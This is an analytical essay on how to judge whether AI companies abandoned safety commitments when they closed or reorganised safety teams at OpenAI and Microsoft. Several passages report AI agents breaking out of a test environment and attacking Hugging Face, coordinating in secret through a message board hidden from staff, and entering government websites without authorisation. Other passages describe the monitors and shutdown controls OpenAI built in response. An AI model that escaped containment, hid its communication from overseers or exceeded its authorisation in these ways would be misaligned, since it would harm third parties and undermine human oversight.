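Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, described the company's executives and board as the audience for his advice. In his farewell post, he also credited the team and the Policy Research team he had led before it with more practical work. They started OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which outsiders probe a model for faults, and led the work on the first several system cards, the documents a company publishes about a model's risks and how it tested for them. The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused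 on advanced AGI safety readiness* called the team "responsible for developing safeguards", which makes it sound more like an engineering group than it seems to have been.

Brundage gave three reasons for leaving OpenAI in October 2024, and did not say which mattered most. He wanted more time for his own research and more freedom to publish it, because OpenAI had become so prominent that he found it hard to publish on every subject he thought important. He accepted that a company may reasonably set some limits, but wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much". He also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen that way. Finally, he felt he had done much of what he set out to do, having already told the executives and board a fair amount about the gaps he saw.

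None of these is an accusation that OpenAI had dropped a promise. Brundage even wrote that he was excited to see the company "continue to ramp up investment in safety culture and processes". He had a reason to be polite, since OpenAI had offered him funding and early access to models for his next project, though he had not decided whether to accept. In *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, Meyer (2024) speculated about a more ordinary grievance. OpenAI had hired several senior policy people, Brundage's job had narrowed, and losing his economics group to one of the new arrivals may have finally led him to leave. Brundage did not immediately respond to a request for comment. He now works on AI policy from outside the companies, as he had planned, running the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, according to Lawfare's *Miles Brundage*.

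The most quoted line in Brundage's post was that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", frontier labs being the companies that build the most capable models. He added that the world wasn't ready either. The Decoder presented this as his reaction to the closure of the team, but in the post he was answering a separate question about how OpenAI and the world were doing. He immediately qualified the statement, saying that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find it controversial and that being ready in 2024 was different from being on track to be ready "at the relevant time".

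With that qualification, the remark is weak evidence of a broken promise. A company can be unready for a technology that doesn't exist yet and still keep every pledge it has made about it. But if OpenAI's leaders agreed that the company wasn't ready, they could hardly defend disbanding the AGI Readiness team by saying it had finished its job.

Brundage's post gives a partial account of who that would be. The economic research group, led by Pamela Mishkin, moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The other staff were to join various teams, and Brundage was working with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to the Mission Alignment team that Achiam was building. As Meyer noticed, Brundage did not say where the remaining people were going. OpenAI's statement to CNBC praised Brundage and wished his research well but did not address the team's work. The account of what would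 happen to that work came from Brundage, who as a manager was well placed to know the plan but was leaving in two days and could not see it through.

The closure of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team could count against the undated statements in the company's 2018 Charter. In it, OpenAI committed itself to doing "the research required to make AGI safe" and to avoiding uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also expected that it would publish less of its research over time and that sharing safety and policy research would become more important. OpenAI did not tie these commitments to any team, and AGI Readiness was a group that did some of the work.

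The Charter's passage on sharing policy research matches the team's work most closely, because publishing such research was a large part of what Brundage and his colleagues did. A critic could support the charge of abandonment by showing that OpenAI published much less of it after October 2024. The closure would help explain that decline but wouldn't prove that it happened. Brundage's complaint about publishing constraints is arguably better evidence than the closure, since the constraints applied while the team still existed. But he described his own frustration and did not say that OpenAI had stopped sharing policy research.

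### Mission Alignment

The Mission Alignment team's purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its closure is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI cut back on technical alignment research, though the team's name could suggest otherwise.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 25 September 2024 that Achiam would lead the new team. Platformer reported that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and two key researchers announced their departures the same day. OpenAI may have created the team partly to reassure people at a bad moment, but this is a guess. Either way, naming a team's leader does not commit a company to keeping the team.

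The team lasted less than a year and a half. By early 2026 OpenAI had moved its seven employees to other teams and made the team's former head, Achiam, "chief futurist". These moves support the view that the closure was an ordinary reorganisation, but they don't show who, if anyone, took over the job of promoting the mission.

The obvious statement to compare with this closure is OpenAI's mission, which opens the Charter. The mission has no date and hardly any content that an outsider could check. OpenAI also had this mission for six years before it had a Mission Alignment team, so it would be odd to say that the company was faithful to its mission without such a team from 2018 to 2024, then abandoned it by returning to the same arrangement. A critic could answer that by 2026 OpenAI was much bigger and more commercial, and needed the team more. That is a fair argument about good management,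 but it doesn't show that the promise included the team.

The projects that Mission Alignment was due to inherit from AGI Readiness are more awkward for OpenAI. If Achiam's team took them on, and they were still running in early 2026, they needed a third team within about sixteen months. One transfer is plausible, but a second gives outsiders more reason to ask for the names of the projects and the people now responsible for them.

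### Rosie Campbell's testimony and the verdict for OpenAI

Rosie Campbell, a former member of AGI Readiness, described the team's closure to a jury in May 2026. Elon Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was suing the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, claiming that they had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders. According to Piedmont Exedra, Campbell testified that the team thought about the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and worried particularly about a few companies controlling too much of the technology. Her testimony matches the Charter's language about concentrated power more closely than anything in Brundage's post does.

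Campbell had watched OpenAI focus less on research and more on products. She said she learned at the end of 2024 that the company was dissolving AGI Readiness and would disband Superalignment too. She or the reporter seems to have got the second date wrong, because CNBC had confirmed the end of Superalignment in May 2024. OpenAI gave members of the teams the chance to find other jobs in the company, but Campbell didn't see one that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, so she left. She told the jury that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission if nobody did "that kind of work".

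Brundage's account of staff joining other teams could easily give the impression that their work moved with them. Campbell's experience suggests that OpenAI offered people a place, but not necessarily the same work. Still, she was one employee and could speak best about her own options. Her remark about the mission also concerned the work, not the team, so it would be evidence against OpenAI only if nobody else there was doing that work.

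On cross-examination, a lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of compute, such as OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that the company needed computing power for commercial products, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". In the newspaper's account, the lawyer questioned her view of what the mission required but not her description of the closure.

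The same disagreement came up with the next live witness, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. He testified that AI safety is a core part of OpenAI's mission. His opinions about OpenAI's conduct rested on facts that Musk's lawyers had asked him to assume. A lawyer for Microsoft, also a defendant, pointed out that OpenAI's nonprofit held a stake worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked whether there was any part of the mission it couldn't pursue for lack of money. The mission is vague enough that Musk's witnesses could measure loyalty to it by safety work and the defence by resources, which is a good reason not to rest a charge of abandonment on the mission alone.

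The jury never had to choose, because on 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, it found that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that the nine jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo described the verdict more accurately than OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt. Molo said, "There's no finding on breach of charitable trust". Savitt called the verdict "a substantive one" and said the jury had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts", which claims too much for a verdict about a three-year time limit.

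The time limit was difficult to apply because it is hard to say on which day someone abandoned an undated pledge. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on investors' profits. OpenAI pointed to 2017, when Musk's direct donations stopped, and to 2019, when it set up its for-profit arm. Neither account dated the breach to the closure of a safety team. Musk filed the case in August 2024, about two months before Brundage announced the end of AGI Readiness, so that team's closure could only have been supporting evidence of a change that Musk said had already happened.

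The judge also instructed the parties not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity, telling them, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Fortune, 2026). If the jury had got past the time limit, it would have had to decide whether OpenAI's leaders misused a charity, not whether they kept any particular safety promise.

OpenAI's lawyers also denied that Musk had secured a binding promise, arguing that his donations had no conditions attached, according to The Decoder (2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Judges there would presumably begin with the time limit, and if Musk won on that point, he would still have to prove what OpenAI had promised him.

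## Establishing whether a team was closed: OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2026

Critics who know what a company promised also need to find out what it did with the team. Reporters usually write that the company "disbanded" it, a word that can describe several quite different events. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. OpenAI denied this, but the two accounts have more in common than a reader would expect from the headlines.

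### What "disbanded" can mean

A company may dismiss the team's staff, as Microsoft did with its ethics and society team in 2023. Outsiders can usually confirm a dismissal quickly, because people who have lost their jobs are often willing to say so and the company gains little by denying it.

A company may instead keep the staff but split them among other teams, as OpenAI did with the seven members of Mission Alignment. The best evidence of a split is a change in reporting lines. If former teammates now have different managers, and none of those managers is responsible for the team's whole task, the team no longer exists, even if nobody has left the company. Outsiders can't see reporting lines, so they depend on staff accounts. Employees know their own manager but may be guessing about everyone else's, so two accounts from people in different specialisms are much stronger evidence than one.

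A team that moves under a new head still exists if the same people work together on the same task and someone below the new head runs it from day to day. The move may weaken the team, especially if the new head also runs the research that the team has to check. A leaked memo or an organisation chart normally settles what happened.

If the company has only renamed the team, lists of its members from before and after will largely match. Separate teams can easily be mistaken for one renamed team. OpenAI's AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness teams had different jobs, and OpenAI founded Preparedness eleven months before it announced Mission Alignment, but CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* called the other two teams "predecessors" of Preparedness.

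Finally, a company can keep a team in name only, with no head, hardly any staff or no influence. Official documents and job titles are poor evidence of whether this has happened, because companies often update them last. The team's headcount and recent output are better evidence. A company that wants to avoid a bad headline has some reason to keep a nominal team rather than close it, so its assurance that the team still exists may be true but give outsiders little information.

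### The team's job, and the July merger

OpenAI gave its Preparedness team forecasting and policy work in October 2023. According to the forum post *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, the team was also to be the company's main one for testing models for catastrophic risk.

Two months later OpenAI assigned the team duties in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities. The team would "drive the technical work and maintenance" of the framework and combine its own research, tests and forecasts into regular reports for the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders who advise on the risks of new models.

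Specialists can test a model's knowledge of viruses and its hacking skills separately, but someone has to combine the results, decide which dangers to look for next and keep the policy current. If OpenAI did divide the team by subject, the best sign that a team remains would be a person or group still doing that work.

OpenAI had reorganised its safety staff shortly before the disputed closure. In July 2026 its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told employees that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in a new post as vice-president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Wired report for this account, counts the change as the second such move in less than two years. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. His job had included the preparedness evaluations. Saachi Jain took over as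 interim head while OpenAI looked for a permanent replacement.

This merger put the safety teams under a new head who was also responsible for research, but Chen's memo, as Stan described it, did not close any of them. The merger makes the later report easier to believe, since it shows that OpenAI was rearranging its safety work that month. It also makes a misunderstanding more likely, because outsiders can mistake a team that has just changed bosses for one that has been closed.

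### The report and the denial

According to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and divided its duties among senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for areas such as biological risk and cybersecurity. The company described the change as streamlining before its IPO. CTech's summary of the report quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that restructuring would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

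On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." TNW's reporter had written up the story without asking the company first. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) includes the denial above the original article and notes that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

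Engadget went further and apologised for its own story. It wrote in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) that it "understands" Dylan Scandinaro is no longer head of preparedness and that this is the only change to the team. Engadget did not identify its source.

CTech, Engadget and TNW all repeated the Financial Times, and the updates at Engadget and TNW relied on the same OpenAI statement. The number of articles therefore shouldn't decide the matter, since the evidence is one newspaper's reporting against one company's word. The newspaper presumably had sources inside OpenAI. The company had a motive to deny an embarrassing story before a share sale, but telling investors something flatly false would have been a legal risk.

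Both sides accept that different people lead the work on different subjects. Constantin wrote that the whole arrangement "is not in dispute", which slightly overstates the agreement, because OpenAI did not agree that these leaders belonged to other teams. They may have led the same subjects inside Preparedness before July, as one would expect in a team covering both viruses and computer security. If so, the division by subject would not be evidence of a reorganisation.

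The dispute is about whether those leaders and their staff still form a team. They were probably not dismissed, since Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job, although Engadget's original text mentioned "staff cuts". OpenAI still uses the team's old name, but it may have divided its staff among other teams, as the Financial Times reported, merged the team into Jain's organisation, or kept it in name only.

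The job titles suggest a merger. A governance document OpenAI published in May 2026 listed the head of safety systems and the head of preparedness as separate posts. By August, Jain was head of safety systems, Scandinaro was reportedly no longer head of preparedness, and the subject leaders reported to Jain. Unless OpenAI has appointed someone else, it no longer has a manager whose whole job is preparedness. Jain may be combining the work herself, but she also runs the rest of safety.

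OpenAI could have shown whether the Preparedness team still existed by naming the person who now runs it, or by saying how many people are in it and who writes its reports to the Safety Advisory Group. Its statement included none of this. Two members of the team could answer the question nearly as well by saying whether they still share a manager below Jain. The staff comment about "a bubbling sense of anxiety", which CTech repeated from the Financial Times, doesn't help answer it because it concerned the company's focus in general.

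On this evidence, a careful critic could write that Preparedness appears to have lost its separate head and that its subject leaders now report to the head of safety. Writing that OpenAI "disbanded" the team, without mentioning the denial, would present a disputed claim as fact.

Most of the criticism was about timing. In July, OpenAI models under test had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI staff at a security conference, the AI agents involved had worked together for months beforehand, leaving each other notes on a message board that employees didn't know about. Closing the catastrophic-risk team a few weeks after the attack would look bad, but it could not have caused the failure, because by everyone's account Preparedness existed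 throughout those months.

Resignations also make it harder to establish whether a team was closed, because they can empty a team without any decision to close it and can make outsiders readier to believe that a closure has happened. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported a "spate of departures" from the safety and alignment teams. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left after less than a year. Joshua Achiam, the former leader of Mission Alignment, whom OpenAI had made chief futurist only that winter, had also left.

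### Whether OpenAI had promised to keep the team

If OpenAI did close the team, it matters whether any promise still in force required the company to have one. The December 2023 framework gave duties to "the Preparedness team" by name. A critic relying on that version could fairly have said that closing the team left no one to carry out the promise as worded.

OpenAI replaced that version in April 2025, and the new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) doesn't mention a Preparedness team. It makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for overseeing the framework, in partnership with an unnamed "safety organization leader". The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decisions and must provide the resources. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. Only a passing remark that "our team" develops or adopts the evaluations suggests that a particular group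 does the technical work.

The 2025 version was evidently still current when the dispute began. OpenAI's governance document of May 2026 refers readers to that version's appendix on decision-making, and in August the company was still using that version's definition of a critical cybersecurity risk almost word for word. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI could close the Preparedness team without breaking its promise, as long as competent people kept testing the models and reporting to the Safety Advisory Group.

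OpenAI made this change publicly but did little to draw attention to it. The 2025 framework ends with a list of twelve changes, one of which is described as a clarification of the company's governance process. The list omits the removal of the team's duties. There were better grounds for objecting to OpenAI loosening its promise in April 2025 than in August 2026, when the company was at most doing what the revised framework already allowed.

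The new wording also shows that the team had little formal power to lose. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend against releasing a model, but OpenAI's leaders can decide without it, and the framework explicitly says it cannot "filibuster". The leaders also appoint its members, for one-year terms. A Preparedness team that reported to this group therefore had influence only if the leaders chose to listen.

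California law also requires OpenAI to describe the arrangements accurately. Since January 2026, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has required large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI's framework is the governance document it released in May 2026. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law.

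OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the head of preparedness among those who may propose changes to the document, along with the Safety Advisory Group, the head of safety systems, the general counsel and several others. It gives the post no other duty and doesn't mention a Preparedness team. If the post no longer exists, one line of the framework is out of date, but the others on the list can still propose changes.

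OpenAI says it will publish any material update to this framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. But the 30 days run from the update, not from the reorganisation that made it necessary, so they never begin if OpenAI leaves the old text unchanged. OpenAI has also promised, without setting a deadline, to keep the framework up to date with its policies and procedures under the Act.

OpenAI's next dated commitment is to complete its first review of the framework by January 2027. It promised a review at least once every 12 months, counting from the day the Act took effect, but didn't promise to publish the result.

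ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policy pages, compared the framework's web page on 21 July and 11 August and found that only the list of featured articles differed. The framework is a separate PDF, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI did not change the text. Nothing in the framework requires OpenAI to have a Preparedness team. If a regulator thought the description had become misleading and asked for a correction, OpenAI could comply by deleting a job title.

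### What OpenAI did after July

A company can also show that it still holds to a pledge by carrying it out. On 7 August, about a week after the alleged closure, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under the framework, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the evaluations to "the past few days" and the conclusion to the previous night.

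So somebody at OpenAI was still running the tests and comparing the results with the framework's thresholds in early August. This is good evidence that the company had not abandoned the framework, but it doesn't show whether those people belonged to a Preparedness team, and the announcement doesn't mention one.

The announcement can also be used to check how well OpenAI kept its promise. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model that reaches the critical level until the company has specified safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. By 18 August, some Astra training and evaluation met those rules, while a significant number of other tasks remained on hold.

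OpenAI could respond that it had specified the new safeguards and stopped whatever did not meet them. It could add that it had only failed to rule out the critical level, although according to its governance framework, it has treated models as crossing a threshold in that situation. A critic could reply that OpenAI was still defining some of the rules while work on Astra continued, and should have stopped everything until it finished. The critic may be right, but that would mean OpenAI carried out the pledge poorly, not that it abandoned it.

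OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Forlini called the pause the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety. The pause is more convincing than the announcement that a coming model may be dangerously good at hacking, because idle training runs cost money, while such an announcement can also serve as advertising.

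The company also admitted that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Under the new system, automated monitors check models as they work and alert the safety, security and research teams to any likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Preparedness is not listed among the teams that receive the alert, but there would be no reason to list it separately if it is now part of the safety organisation.

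A second pause began in late September, after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, entered government websites without authorisation. The company stopped training its most advanced models and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. The following week it also delayed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

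The delay is useful evidence because customers could see it themselves, whereas they had to take the company's word for what happened inside its training runs. It also shows that a named senior person was publicly answering for a safety decision, which used to be one role of a dedicated team's head. But Jain was talking about a model that might disobey its instructions. The Preparedness Framework mainly tracks how much help a model could give with weapons, hacking or AI research, so her remarks are better evidence about safety at OpenAI in general than about the work in dispute.

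OpenAI has since made new promises. In August it said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices" but gave no date. When the rewritten Preparedness Framework appears, critics should compare it with the 2025 version to see who has to do the testing and who combines the results.

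The controls OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November are more definite. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. An outside inspector could test both claims, unlike a statement that a team still exists. But like most of what OpenAI announced after July, these measures address hacking and models that escape control. They are much weaker evidence about its work on biological and chemical risks, which were also part of the Preparedness team's job.

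## Checking a company's claim that the work moved to other teams

The charge that a company abandoned its pledge mostly fails if other teams are doing the closed team's work. But executives tend to say so in the week of the closure, when it is still a forecast. Outsiders can check later whether it came true.

### Five things to trace

The check consists of following five things from the closed team to its supposed successors.

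| What to trace | What supports the company | What counts against it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Most of the staff stayed and work on the same problems | They left, or stayed and do something else | Professional profiles, author lists, farewell posts |
| Money or compute | The successors received the old team's budget on top of their own | The successors took on the work with nothing extra | Very little, unless the company publishes it or staff leak it |
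| Research or review agenda | The successors continue the old projects and start similar ones | Projects stop and nobody explains why | Papers, test results, tools, job advertisements |
| Authority over products | Somebody outside the product team can still delay a release | Reviewers can only advise the manager who wants to launch | Published release rules, and the occasional delay |
| A named person | One senior person answers for the whole of the old task | Several people answer for parts of it and nobody for the rest | Job titles, signatures, public testimony |

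Staff are the easiest to follow, but both critics and companies give them too much weight. An offer to stay may not include the old work, as Rosie Campbell found at OpenAI. A safety researcher who moves to a product team and works on making the product faster still looks to outsiders like retained safety staff.

Budgets are the hardest to follow. The best question to ask a company is whether the receiving teams got more people or compute. If a team with a full schedule inherits another team's task without either, it will have to neglect something, probably the task with no deadline.

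The agenda leaves the best public record. A critic can list what the closed team was doing in its last year and look for each item under the successors' names. Research papers appear long after the work, so one published four months after a closure probably describes what the old team did and is poor evidence that anybody is continuing it. A project that began after the closure is much better evidence.

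A critic tracing authority first has to find out whether the old team had any. If it had a say over releases, the critic then has to find out who has that say now and who decides that person's pay.

Someone has to be responsible for all of the work. Separate leaders for biological risk and hacking, like those at OpenAI, are not enough unless someone also combines their work.

The wording of the pledge determines which of the five matters most. If the company promised compute, people and job titles can't make up for missing compute. If it promised to test its models, the critic should concentrate on the agenda and on authority. For a vaguer pledge, a reasonable minimum is that outsiders can find some of the old agenda continuing and someone responsible for it. Repeating the check after a year or so is also worthwhile, since reassigned staff can drift to other work or lose their jobs in the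 next reorganisation.

### Whether safety work needs a central team

Some companies say they closed a central team because other teams can do the work better. Their best argument is that a central reviewer often first sees a product when it is nearly finished and any serious change is expensive, while a specialist who sits with the designers hears about a feature when it is still a sketch. Working alongside the designers also means fewer handovers. A central team has to write down its concerns, and a product team then has to work out what they mean for its own software, so either side can misunderstand the other. A small central team also can't attend many design meetings in a company with more than 200,000 employees.

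Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) makes a version of this argument. The company had concluded that "a single team or a single discipline" would not meet its objectives. It copied the arrangement it already used for privacy, security and accessibility, which has a senior leader in each main business group and a network of "champions" who help colleagues apply the rules.

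The comparison with security is a good one, but it doesn't support closing the central safety team. Large companies that put security engineers in product teams generally also keep a central security department with its own head and the power to require fixes.

Critics of spreading safety work across teams worry most about ownership, because when every team is partly responsible, each can assume that another is dealing with a problem. Specialists also become less independent. A specialist inside a product team usually has a manager whose own success depends on launching the product, and that manager writes the specialist's performance review. The specialist may know about a fault months before a central reviewer would, but have much less freedom to object.

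Some safety work also has no product team to move to, such as Superalignment's research on controlling systems that don't exist yet. A manager with a launch date has little reason to fund that research. A researcher who studies the harms of image generators, by contrast, can join the team that builds the generators.

### Evidence from workplaces, banks and NASA

Nobody seems to have compared central and spread-out safety teams across AI companies in a way that would settle this. Researchers have studied similar questions in other organisations, where there are more cases and clearer results.

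One of these studies, *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006), is about making management less white and male. It draws on workforce reports that 708 private US workplaces filed with the federal government between 1971 and 2002, and on interviews with someone at each workplace about which of seven diversity programmes it had adopted and when. It compares each workplace with itself over time, so lasting differences between employers, such as one always having cared more about diversity, can't explain the result.

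Three of the programmes (affirmative action plans, full-time diversity staff, and committees drawn from different departments) made somebody responsible for progress. After employers appointed full-time staff, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by 11%, a black woman by 13% and a black man by 14%. After they set up a committee, the odds rose by 19%, 27% and 12% respectively. The other four programmes, which tried to change managers' attitudes or help women and minorities find contacts and mentors, did less well. Diversity training, the most common of the four, made no clear difference for white women or black men, and the odds for black women fell by 7%.

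The absolute changes were small, with a committee typically raising black women's share of management jobs from about 1.4% to 1.8%. But the pattern held when Kalev and colleagues looked only at workplaces that adopted a given programme at some point, and some of the weaker programmes worked better where someone was also responsible for results. Their explanation is that a goal which is "everyone's responsibility but no one's primary responsibility" loses out to production quotas and financial targets.

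This evidence counts against an AI company that closes a team and leaves nobody in charge. It also counts against the view that the owner must be a separate team, because the committees consisted of people with other jobs, and they did better than full-time staff for women and nearly as well for black men.

The findings apply only partly to AI. Employers in the sample rarely discontinued a programme, so the study measures the effect of adding an owner, and removing one might have a smaller effect if people keep up their habits. A diversity committee can also count managers every year to see whether it is succeeding, but no similar number exists for AI safety, so an owner might achieve less there.

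Banks provide a better test of independence. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) scored US bank holding companies on how strong and independent their risk managers were. Companies with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and lower tail risk (exposure to rare but very large losses) during it. Higher scores also went with lower tail risk over the whole period from 1995 to 2010.

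An early draft suggests how this may have happened. Ellul and Yerramilli collected the information by hand for the 74 largest listed bank holding companies. Banks that scored well in 2006 had less exposure to private-label mortgage-backed securities, which are bundles of home loans without a government-backed guarantee. These securities lost a great deal of money in the crisis.

The result may arise because cautious banks hire strong risk managers and would have avoided trouble anyway. It held when Ellul and Yerramilli controlled for each bank's size, profitability, governance and chief executive's pay incentives, and for any fixed differences between banks. These controls make that explanation less likely but don't rule it out, since a bank's board could become more cautious and strengthen its risk department in the same year.

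This is probably the most relevant evidence from outside AI, because AI companies, like banks, compete for profit while running a small risk of something very bad. But the researchers scored how much standing risk managers had, not whether a bank kept a particular team. An AI company could close a weak safety team, give a strong executive the power to stop releases, and score higher than before.

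The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in 2003, examined a single disaster in far more depth. A piece of foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

NASA had safety staff, and some of them attended the meetings where managers discussed the foam, but the board found that they had been largely silent. It thought this was partly because the shuttle programme paid for much of its own safety oversight, so safety staff depended on the managers they were supposed to challenge. The board recommended a separate technical authority, paid for by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could waive a technical standard.

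The shuttle accident shows that an organisation can have safety specialists in the right meetings and get little benefit from them, which is a risk for any company that moves its safety staff into product teams. Having a central safety office proves little either, since NASA had one at headquarters that didn't directly control the shuttle's safety staff. One accident can't show how often an independent authority would prevent others.

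The board's remedy would be harder to copy in AI. NASA had detailed engineering standards, and an independent authority could refuse to waive them. AI companies write most of their own standards and can revise them, so an independent reviewer would also need some control over the standards.

This evidence gives a company good reason to put someone in charge of safety who doesn't report to the people launching the product, but much less reason to insist that all the safety specialists work on one team.

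### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in March 2023, four months before it signed the White House commitments, so those promises can't have depended on the team. The closest undated pledge was the company's AI principles, which it formally adopted in 2018, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). The principles are six general values, such as fairness and accountability, and they don't include a commitment to any team.

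Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which survived, wrote the company's rules, and the ethics and society team helped designers apply them. Platformer reported that the team invented a role-playing game called Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harms a product might cause. Just before it closed, the team was working on the risks of putting OpenAI's models into Microsoft's products.

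The October 2022 reorganisation left the team with roughly seven people. John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, explained the decision at a staff meeting, and Platformer obtained a recording. He said that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were applying "very very high" pressure to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly, so much of the team would move elsewhere. One employee asked him to reconsider, and he said he didn't think he would.

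Montgomery also told them that the team would survive. "It's not that it's going away — it's that it's evolving," he said, with more of the effort going into product teams. About five months later, on 6 March 2023, he called the remaining members to a meeting, where they learned that Microsoft was eliminating the team. Montgomery may have meant what he said in October, but anyone who accepted his assurance then and never checked again would have been wrong by spring.

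Microsoft made the final cut during company-wide layoffs of 10,000 people, but it gave a different reason for closing the team. In its May 2023 post, it called the closure a "hard decision" guided by its experience of which structures worked best. It said it had already moved former members into user research and design teams, and had invested in the team that sold access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service.

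Most of the people can be traced at least to a type of team, except the last seven, because Microsoft let their team go without describing any transfer of their work. If the company's aim was to put ethics specialists closer to products, it is hard to see why it didn't move these seven as well, and the post doesn't explain this.

A count of staff is the best available substitute for spending figures. In May 2023 Microsoft had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. A year later, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) gave a total of over 400, more than half of them full time. The full-time staff had therefore grown from 129 to at least 200, a proportionally larger increase than in the total.

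Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) reported that the additional members included existing employees as well as new hires, but it isn't clear how many were new. Microsoft may have moved the existing employees from other jobs, which would be a real investment, or changed how it described the jobs they already had. The Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, argued in *Who’s Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) that the total was unimpressive in any case. It guessed that 400 people amounted to about 300 full-time posts, or at most 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce. The group was criticizing how much Microsoft was doing, which doesn't suggest that the company had stopped.

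A more basic problem is that the team was too small to affect the totals much. Seven people are 2% of 350, so Microsoft could end everything the team did and still report growth a few months later. A company-wide headcount can help answer the charge that Microsoft gave up on responsible AI, but it can't show that anybody still helps designers the way the ethics and society team did.

The team's last projects are more useful for checking such a claim. In 2022 it wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from written descriptions using an OpenAI model. The researchers found that a prompt with little more than an artist's name could produce images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". They proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for their name. Employees told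 Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several test countries. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had led to further work by its responsible AI team.

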